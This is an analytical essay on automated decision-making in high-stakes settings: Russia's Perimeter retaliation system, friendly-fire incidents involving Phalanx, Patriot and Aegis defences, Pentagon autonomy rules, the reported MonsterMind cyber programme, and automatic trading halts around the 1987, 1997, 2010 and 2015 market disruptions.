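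The people Hines and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the system could launch missiles automatically. In December 1992 Korobushin said that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would set it off, and "there was no need for anyone to push a button." Kataev described a similar system, with automatic triggers attached to each command rocket. But General Andrian Danilevich, who had written Soviet war plans, said four days after Korobushin's interview that the military had considered an automatic trigger and abandoned it as too dangerous.

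Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, agreed with Danilevich that the trigger "was never realized", as Hines and colleagues record. He said that he and his staff had designed it and that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin himself told the Americans that the trigger existed.

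Korobushin and Kataev may not be independent witnesses, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, with Kataev taking part. The interviewers usually tried to keep their subjects apart to prevent this kind of influence. Korobushin also had a motive to exaggerate, since he was answering a question about American plans to target Soviet leaders and used the system to argue that those plans would have been "futile". Surikov's story, however, fits the document. Hines thought Akhromeev must have rejected the trigger after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and Belyakov was complaining about neglect in 1985.

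Hines concluded that engineers had designed the trigger and perhaps built a prototype, but that it wasn't clear whether anyone had put it into service. Most likely, a crew made the decision and machines did almost everything else. This is less certain for later years, because a complaint from 1985 can't show what the military did afterwards.

Sources give different dates for when Perimeter entered service. Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, Thompson says 1985, and Blair's 2003 article says 1984. Korobushin mentioned a system from 1977 that could order missile launches. Some of these dates probably refer to different stages, such as the first command rockets, the full test and the formal start of combat duty.

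### Did it let Soviet leaders wait?

Perimeter's defenders say it made a mistaken war less likely. If Soviet radar picked up something that could be an attack or a flock of geese, a leader without Perimeter might lose the chance to retaliate if he waited to find out. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. Yarynich said this was its purpose, "to avoid a tragic mistake". Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson it was meant to "cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who would know that revenge was certain.

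The threshold formula supports the reasoning. Suppose a leader considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad as losing the ability to retaliate. He should then fire when he is more than about 91 per cent sure of an attack. If Perimeter would preserve nine-tenths of the retaliation, he loses only a tenth as much by waiting, and his threshold rises to about 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but the threshold would rise for any leader who trusts the system to work.

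It is harder to show that Perimeter actually restrained Soviet leaders. Thompson writes that it did so well during the hottest days of the Cold War, but he also dates its entry into service to 1985, after the worst of those days and after Petrov's false alarm in September 1983. He gives no example of a leader switching it on and waiting. The Soviets already preferred to wait before Perimeter existed, so at most the system could have kept that preference reasonable once the Pershing missiles arrived.

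Some of the interviews cast doubt even on that. Korobushin said his main aim had been a force that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, and that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. This is closer to Dvorkin's account of Soviet policy than to Podvig's. Surikov went further, saying the leaders who really understood the forces preferred to strike first in a crisis because they didn't believe the missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond. If he was right, Perimeter had not convinced these leaders, who were the hotheads it was supposed to calm.

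Using Perimeter to gain time also creates a safety problem. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that it was switched off except in a crisis. But leaders can use it to gain time only if they switch it on when a warning is doubtful, so each time it restrained them, it would be armed during an alarm that might be false.

### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

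George Shultz, US secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter. Yuli Kvitsinsky, a leading Soviet arms negotiator when the system was new, had not been told about it either. Perimeter could not deter American planners who did not know it existed. If they had attacked in the belief that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, both countries could have been destroyed.

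Secrecy makes sense if the purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, because only they had to know. The Soviet military also wanted secrecy because it feared that the Americans would work out how to disable the system. Later events partly support that fear. Blair wrote in 2003 that American targeting officers regarded the bunker inside Kosvinsky mountain, in the Urals, as the "crown jewel" of Russia's wartime command system. He suggested that the bunker's completion might explain Washington's interest in a new nuclear weapon for destroying deep bunkers.

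The Soviet government could have announced that Perimeter existed without saying where it was or how it worked. The United States did roughly this with Looking Glass, its airborne command post, which Thompson says the Americans told the Soviet Union all about. Belyakov's proposal to notify the enemy shows that at least one Soviet official understood the value of disclosure. In 2009, Yarynich still wanted Russia to publicise Perimeter, and thought that silence would make future crises more dangerous.

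Even if the Soviet Union had publicized Perimeter, the system would not have been the kind of binding commitment that Schelling described. It was meant to allow retaliation if Soviet leaders were killed. While they were alive, they had to switch it on and could presumably switch it off again, so an enemy could still hope to bargain with them.

### Alone in the bunker

Yarynich considered the crew the final safeguard. Even if a string of accidents met every condition, he said, at least one person would have to act before a launch. Thompson objected that this person would be a soldier underground, with sensors going off, timers running and every sign that the enemy had just destroyed his country. Soldiers train to follow checklists. When Thompson asked him what he would do in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

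Petrov could look at other evidence and report to his superiors, but the bunker crew would receive authority only when there was nobody left to call. They might have little information beyond the readings that had given them that authority, and they would have no obvious way to find out if those readings were wrong.

Soviet officers sometimes refused to act on a mistaken order, as most command centres did during a false alert in the mid-1970s. But that alert came on an ordinary day in peacetime, whereas the Perimeter bunker crew would be on duty because their leaders already feared an attack.

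The designers also had reason not to want an officer who might hesitate. By the time the decision reached him, retaliation would save nothing, so Perimeter could guarantee it only if he would launch anyway. But an officer who was more certain to launch was less useful as a safeguard.

The missile crews could not correct him either, as American crews might have done, because Perimeter's order went straight to the missiles.

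### Conditions met by mistake

The obvious accidents would probably not have set Perimeter off. An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no flash or radiation, and a reactor accident releases radiation without a large pressure wave. If the equipment required several of these effects together, as Korobushin said, natural events would rarely produce the right combination. A fault in the software that combined the readings would be harder to rule out. Thompson suggested that a computer virus, an earthquake, a meltdown and a power cut might coincide and trigger the system, but Yarynich dismissed the idea.

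A single real nuclear explosion is more worrying. Slate's article asks whether an accident or a terrorist bomb could trigger the system. A bomb in Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff at the same moment. One event would then satisfy both conditions, so they would not be independent checks on each other. The time delay would not help, since it applied only while a link was still working.

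The sensors could establish that a nuclear weapon had exploded, but not whose it was or whether more were coming. If an officer in the bunker knew that there had been only one explosion, he might have suspected an accident, as his leaders might have. None of these accounts says he could choose targets or launch a smaller attack, so his only options may have been to launch a full attack or not to launch at all.

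Such a bomb would matter only if Perimeter was already switched on. Blair says that nobody can know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rises in a nuclear crisis.

### What else could have protected the order

Danilevich thought that an automatic trigger was unnecessary as well as dangerous. The Soviet Union could keep a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that an attacker could hardly destroy. The General Staff, the rocket forces, the air force and the navy each had a separate command centre that could send them an order. He said that planners considered a tenth of the original arsenal enough to cause unacceptable damage. On that view, the country needed only a good chance that one of the centres would reach some of the surviving missiles.

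This is Schelling's remedy applied to command posts as well as missiles. It is expensive, and judging by Kalashnikov's figures, the Soviet Union seems to have lacked it for years. Perimeter may well have been a quicker way to repair a bad communications network. The command rockets would have served that purpose just as well if a surviving leader had given the order.

### Perimeter today

Russia has kept the system. Ryabikhin reports that General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a public taunt in 2025, but his remark is poor evidence of the system's condition.

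Saying that Perimeter is "on combat duty" may only mean that crews maintain it and could switch it on. Thompson said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was "on lower alert" and that nobody was waiting for an American attack. Podvig had described it to him as "just another cog in the machine".

Russia appears to have modernised Perimeter, though few details are available. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to keep the system up to date, and in 2003 he reported that the Kosvinsky bunker had recently begun operating. The bunker can send very-low-frequency radio signals through the granite to distant forces. Yarynich said in 2009 that engineers were continually upgrading Perimeter, and he was no longer sure whether the crew would use a button, a key or some other switch.

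Russia has also been modernising its ordinary command network. Ryabikhin wrote in 2019 that a new version would send orders directly to the missile launchers, a feature that used to set Perimeter apart. He also repeated a claim, which he called unconfirmed, that artificial intelligence software runs the core of Perimeter.

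## Air, missile and network defences that fire by themselves

The Soviet high command apparently refused to let Perimeter trigger a launch by itself, but navies have let ship defences fire by themselves for decades. In 2015 the American defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that could choose and attack targets under human supervision. Incoming missiles leave hardly any time to decide and carry no crew, and the defenders can stop firing when the attack is over.

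### Seconds at sea

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. Radar waves bend slightly in the atmosphere and reach a little past the visible horizon. If the antenna is h₁ metres above the water and the missile is h₂ metres above it, the radar can first see the missile at a distance in kilometres of about

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

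With the antenna at 25 metres and the missile at 4, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√25 + √4), or about 29 kilometres away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 290 metres a second and arrives 100 seconds after it crosses the horizon. A supersonic missile flying at 800 metres a second takes 36 seconds.

The crew will have less time than this, because the radar has to pick the missile out from reflections off the waves and follow it long enough to establish a track. If this takes 10 seconds and officers then spend 30 seconds checking the track and deciding what to do, the slower missile will still be 17 kilometres away when they finish. The ship can then launch an interceptor, and perhaps a second if the first misses. The faster missile will have hit the ship four seconds before the officers finish deciding.

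Doubling the antenna's height to 50 metres with a taller mast gives the crew only another 11 seconds against the supersonic missile. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile about 230 kilometres away and give the ship nearly five minutes' warning, which is enough for people to make the decision. But a navy can't keep such an aircraft above every ship all the time.

If the interceptors miss, the last defence is a gun that can hit a missile up to about 1.5 kilometres away. If it hits the missile within about 500 metres of the ship, the wreckage may still strike the ship. The slower missile crosses the kilometre between those distances in 3.4 seconds and the faster one in 1.25 seconds. The shells take more than a second to travel 1.5 kilometres, so the gun has to open fire before the missile is in range.

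### Settings chosen in advance

The Phalanx is a gun of this kind, with six barrels and search and tracking radars on the same mount. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells as well as the target. Before firing, its software checks whether the object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could still turn enough to hit the ship. It doesn't send a friend-or-foe query. The crew decides whether the gun fires by itself or only on command, and can stop it from firing.

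Such simple tests can go wrong. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett*, set to automatic, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. A few rounds hit the *Missouri* but injured nobody. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx locked on to an American attack plane instead of the practice target it was towing, and shot the plane down. Both airmen ejected safely.

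Leaving an automatic gun off can be worse than leaving it on. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automatic gun, the Phalanx, was on standby and never fired.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and many destroyers, connects a radar to interceptor missiles that can reach targets more than 100 kilometres away. A mistake can therefore kill people far from the ship, so the settings need to be more detailed. Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes these settings in *Army of None* (2018). Before a mission, crews write "doctrine" statements that set how the system responds to radar contacts with a certain speed, altitude, heading or identity. In the more cautious modes, a person must approve each shot. In a mode called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that fits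 the statements unless a sailor stops it.

The ship's captain can allow automatic fire against low, fast missiles while keeping decisions about aircraft for himself. He writes the trigger condition when he has time to think, and he can change it when the ship moves to busier waters. A separate switch blocks all firing. This is probably the best-designed handover in military use, but it depends on the captain foreseeing what else might fit his description of a missile.

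### Patriot over Iraq

The Patriot is a ground-based battery that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify what the radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In automatic mode, the battery fires at threats unless the crew intervenes, while in semi-automatic mode a person has to order the launch.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reported that Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight definite successes and one probable success. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

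The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The pilot, Kevin Main, had just begun his descent. According to the British inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe signal and got no reply, so they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed Main and his navigator, David Williams, instantly.

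Several earlier decisions and faults had made this mistake likely. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available around the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have, and was so broad that a descending Tornado matched it. The aircraft's encrypted friend-or-foe equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the airmen no warning. A simpler, unencrypted mode might have identified the plane, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider airspace.

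The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than a sailor operating a Phalanx has. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so the person who launched the missile had already been taught what to do when the symbol appeared. The crew had practised against generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. FlightGlobal calls the operators newly trained, while the inquiry considered them fully trained.

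US Central Command put more of the blame on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry also found that the transponder had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors and the rules themselves as another. The British view is more convincing, because some transponders will fail in a big air war and a safe system can't treat a missing signal as strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

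The second victim was Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* in an F/A-18 on 2 April (The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004)). This time the Patriot system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, Patriot units had kept their launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. When the false missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be readied, but did not order them to fire. The battery was still in automatic mode and fired at once. If he is right, the standby safeguard depended on everybody remembering whether the battery was in automatic mode.

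In a third incident, the pilot of an American fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked its radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had been tracking the plane by mistake.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why the Patriots were "even shooting at aircraft". He said the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was American or British.

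The Defense Science Board's figures support him. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 4,600 for a ballistic missile, half of what it labelled ballistic missiles would be friendly aircraft. The risk was greater than this because about 60 batteries were watching and each might see the same plane. The board estimated that there could have been millions of such observations, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

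The threshold formula suggests that the error lay in estimating p, not in setting the firing threshold too low. A battery crew that ignores a real anti-radiation missile may die, and one that fires at a friendly jet may kill two people, so B and C are about equal and firing makes sense when an attack is more likely than not. The Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects coming towards it would be hostile, and nobody adjusted its criteria or the crews' training enough for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

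The board recommended giving operators more control through changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted better friend-or-foe equipment, protected corridors for returning aircraft, and better links between air defences. The corridors are especially attractive because they make mistakes less likely without taking up decision time. More human control is harder to get right. An operator who must approve each shot but has only the computer's information will tend to approve it, a habit researchers call automation bias. If dozens of missiles arrive at once, approval may also take too long. The board expected future wars to be harder than this one, with Patriots fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time.

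### The *Vincennes*

People can also misjudge a target even when the machine's data is correct. On 3 July 1988 the American Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered them to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

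Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, had the data recorded by Aegis, which showed the airliner climbing steadily along an ordinary commercial route. In the last minutes, though, crew members told Rogers that it was descending and speeding up. One sailor had also reported a military friend-or-foe code, possibly because his equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up a different aircraft on the ground.

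Rogers had a little under four minutes between learning about the aircraft and deciding to fire. His crew had warnings of a possible Iranian attack and knew what had happened to the *Stark* a year earlier. Fogarty's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led sailors to distort what they read. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, decided that the same aircraft was no threat.

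The equipment was also partly to blame. The large displays in front of Rogers didn't show whether a track was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to read its altitude twice on a smaller screen and compare the numbers. A computer could easily have done this, and it should not have been left to a frightened person during a gunfight.

Aegis could have served Rogers better by showing him plainly that the aircraft was climbing and leaving the decision to him. He had enough time to use that information. A rule that allowed fire only at descending aircraft would also have saved the airliner, but it would not have protected the Tornado. The Patriot's computer correctly detected that the Tornado was descending but misclassified it as a threat when the pilot was coming in to land.

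### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

In the 2026 fighting with Iran, friendly aircraft have again shared the sky with drones and missiles. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that American forces lost three F-15s to friendly fire in the early weeks of the war. One of the pilots was shot down again about a month later by an Iranian missile, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. CBS describes the first shootdown as a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident, which leaves unclear whether a ground battery or another aircraft fired.

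On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes this to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces in the area. The pilot survived, and the investigation continues. None of these losses is yet clear evidence of a mistake by an automatic air defence.

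The loss of an American F/A-18 in December 2024 is closer to the older cases. The Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot it down over the Red Sea while US ships were trying to intercept missiles from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Both airmen survived. A Navy investigation criticised the captain's decision to fire, so having a person decide didn't prevent this loss either.

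### What the Pentagon's rules exempt

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development, and three to approve it again before forces receive it. The directive exempts operator-supervised defences like these from that review if they select only equipment, such as missiles or drones, as targets.

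The U.S. Department of Defense defines "operator-supervised" to mean that the operator can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is optimistic for a Phalanx. Systems exempt from senior review still need the ordinary testing, training and legal review. But a Patriot defending its own crew appears to fit the exemption well, and one in that role killed the Tornado's crew. Senior officials might have missed the overly broad criteria for identifying missiles anyway, and the testers and trainers were in a better position to catch them.

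The exemption has grown. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered the local defence of crewed craft and installations, and explicitly barred these systems from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version also covers networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and weapons that protect deployed uncrewed craft. The second addition is harder to justify by the usual argument. If a missile hits an uncrewed boat, the navy loses the boat but no crew, so B is much smaller than it was for the *Stark*, yet a mistaken shot in the boat's defence can still kill an aircrew.

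The update ordered by President Trump on 5 June 2026 was due by 3 September. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews would risk friendly fire. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into hitting allied forces or civilians so that the host country would expel American troops. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending in late July, and no replacement seems to have been published by mid-October.

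Other parts of the policy are in dispute. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently" dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment. A Senate defence bill would put that requirement into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Analysts at CSIS want the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets to other weapons. That definition would fit a networked defence, where the decision to fire may be made far from the launcher.

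### Blocking an attack and striking back

The directive doesn't apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace. Some attacks there also move too fast for a person to respond, so ordinary security products block suspicious traffic or disconnect infected machines without human approval.

Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a more ambitious programme called MonsterMind to the journalist James Bamford for a 2014 article in *Wired*. He said it would search internet traffic for the patterns of a foreign cyberattack and automatically block the attack from entering the country. It could also, he said, counterattack the apparent source with no human involved. Snowden is the main public source for this, and there is no public confirmation that the NSA ever used the system in that way.

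He objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital. He also thought the programme would need to inspect nearly all private communications entering the United States, which he considered unconstitutional.

Software needs much weaker evidence to block traffic than to strike back, because an administrator can unblock harmless traffic and most of the damage is a delay. But cutting off a hospital or a power company for an hour can hurt people, and an attacker can forge traffic from a computer that the defender depends on, hoping that the defender will block it. Designers can limit this harm by making blocks expire unless a person renews them, and by listing connections that software may never cut.

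A counterattack can be justified only if the defender has identified the right attacker. Suppose the software estimates a 99 per cent chance that an attack is under way and, if it is, a 70 per cent chance that a particular country is responsible. By those estimates, a counterattack on that country has about a 69 per cent chance of hitting the right target. Better detection alone could raise that to at most 70 per cent. A mistake could damage an innocent country's systems, and that country may not believe that the counterattack was a computer error.

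A successful block also reduces the benefit of striking back quickly, because it has already stopped most of the harm. The case for striking back quickly is stronger when an attack comes from so many machines that blocking can't keep up, and the only way to stop it is to disable the computers directing it. Even then, those computers may belong to a hospital that the attacker has hacked. If the block holds even partly, the defenders have time to find out who owns the computers before anyone strikes back.

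## Market crashes and automatic trading halts

A stock exchange can reasonably halt trading on fairly weak evidence, because an unnecessary halt usually does little harm beyond a short delay. But traders know the rules and respond to them, which makes halts harder to design. Investors may sell faster, for example, because they expect the market to close. Many investors also trade by automatic rules of their own, and some of those rules have made crashes worse.

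### Selling by rule in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a preset rule to sell as prices fell and buy back as they rose. They could sell index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, instead of the shares. Its promoters expected portfolio insurance to cost less than protecting shares with put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of a task force that investigated the crash recalls that investors were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way.

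The rule could work for one fund but not for everyone at once. Suppose each fall of 1 per cent makes the insured funds sell enough to push prices down by another k per cent, which causes more selling. An initial fall of 1 per cent then grows to 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k) per cent. If k is 0.45, the total is about 1.8 per cent. If twice as much money follows the rule and k doubles to 0.9, the total is 10 per cent. Testing the rule on prices from years when few funds used it would not have revealed this effect.

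The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) says that perhaps the most widely held view of the 1987 crash is that portfolio insurers drove futures below the value of the underlying shares. In this account, arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. But Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* lists portfolio insurance as one of several likely causes.

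The crash also overwhelmed trading systems. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told the US Senate that printers on the New York Stock Exchange had jammed, so nobody could print order tickets (Angel (2010), in *Testimony of James J. Angel*). A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that such breakdowns had halted trading haphazardly. It recommended designing halts in advance instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". This is a strong argument for a preset halt, because the alternative in a real crash is a haphazard halt rather than an orderly market.

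### Thresholds that went out of date

The exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12 per cent, would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two. As the Dow rose over the following years, these thresholds came to represent smaller percentage falls.

The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October that year, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2.36 pm, a loss of only 4.54 per cent, and trading stopped for the first time under the rules. It resumed half an hour later. By 3.30 pm the Dow had lost another 200 points, and the market closed for the day.

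According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign that the market was running out of buyers. Many people also suspected that the second threshold had made things worse, because it was close to the first and investors knew it would end trading for the day. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher, at 10%, 20% and 30%.

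### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

By mid-afternoon on 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had made American investors nervous, and buyers were scarce. At 2.32 pm a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large companies. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), press reports named the firm as Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

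The firm left the selling to an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) reprints the description of this rule from the summary of the official report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In an earlier sale, the same firm had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in the earlier sale and 20 minutes in this one.

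High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2.41 and 2.44 pm. During those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total. For the next minute and a half they passed contracts back and forth among themselves, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes.

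The algorithm's rule treated all this trading as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. The rule calls for selling 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 do, even if the increase consists of the same contracts being traded repeatedly. A person watching the price would probably have sold more slowly.

By 28 seconds past 2.45 pm, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange designed this pause to halt chains of "stop orders", which investors place in advance to sell if a price falls far enough. During the pause, traders could enter, change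 or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to recover.

Five seconds gave people almost no time to think, but computers could send new buy orders while the selling was suspended. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders initially stayed much lower than before, according to FIA, a futures industry association. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if real news were driving prices down.

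### Buyers who switched themselves off

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when price data looked unreliable, and Angel argues that heavy trading had slowed the data feeds enough to trigger these stops. Firms that didn't notice the problem kept selling. Stopping was the safe response for each firm, but it removed many of the buyers who would normally have limited the fall. A firm's kill switch, by contrast, protects the market from the firm's own faulty orders.

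Between 2.40 and 3.00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. Many came from small investors, including those whose stop orders sold automatically at whatever price was available. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 per cent, according to the SEC. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, points out that orders went to other exchanges that had not. The consulting company Accenture traded at one cent on one of those exchanges.

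Most prices had recovered by 3.08 pm. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because the Dow fell about 9 per cent, short of the first threshold of 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered it, because the rules at the time allowed no first-level halt after 2.30 pm. Angel was relieved that there was no long closure, because the public might have blamed bad news from Greece and sold even more when trading resumed.

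### What caused the flash crash

Researchers still dispute how much the sell algorithm contributed to the crash. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the algorithm could not have forced prices down directly because it never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the sell orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. Other researchers found unusual trading patterns hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile.

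Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell, which weakens the claim that a sudden change in their behaviour caused the crash. But their usual willingness to buy was no protection against a sale of 75,000 contracts, because they and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000. An early version of this research informed the official report, so the two are not independent.

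*Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) criticizes the regulators for producing impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the same report that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). The US government later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed orders he meant to cancel, but that claim is disputed too. Most plausibly, the algorithm made an already fragile market much worse. The case for the five-second pause is stronger, though it rests mainly on the timing, since prices began to recover as soon as the pause ended.

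### The American rules today

In 2012 the exchanges adopted the market-wide rules that still apply. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3.25 pm.

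On 11 March 2020, for example, the index closed at about 2,741, which set the next day's thresholds at 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10 (People's Pundit Daily, 2020). At 9.35 am on 12 March, the index fell through the first threshold, 7 per cent below the previous close, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index later dropped to about 2,479, down 9.58 per cent, but trading continued because the 7 per cent halt could not happen again that day and the index was still 94 points above the second threshold.

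A system called Limit Up-Limit Down sets price bands for individual securities. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can sell it for less than $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. But the band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value in an afternoon if it falls gradually.

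### Halts at the opening bell

On 24 August 2015 the price bands contributed to the disruption. The E-mini reached its 5 per cent limit and trading in it paused from 9.25 to 9.30 am, so traders lost their main guide to prices just before the stock market opened. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints an SEC research note, reports that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 then opened 5.2 per cent down.

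Such exchange-traded funds hold many shares, and arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. They can't do this reliably when the shares are not trading. Paul Schatz, an investment adviser, told InvestmentNews that some of his funds fell 40 per cent in ten minutes, before their underlying shares had opened. The bands set off more than a thousand pauses that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and each pause removed another price that traders could have used to value other securities. The SEC note did not explain why the funds fell so far, so it is unclear how much of the fall the pauses caused. There was no market-wide halt because the index never fell 7 per cent.

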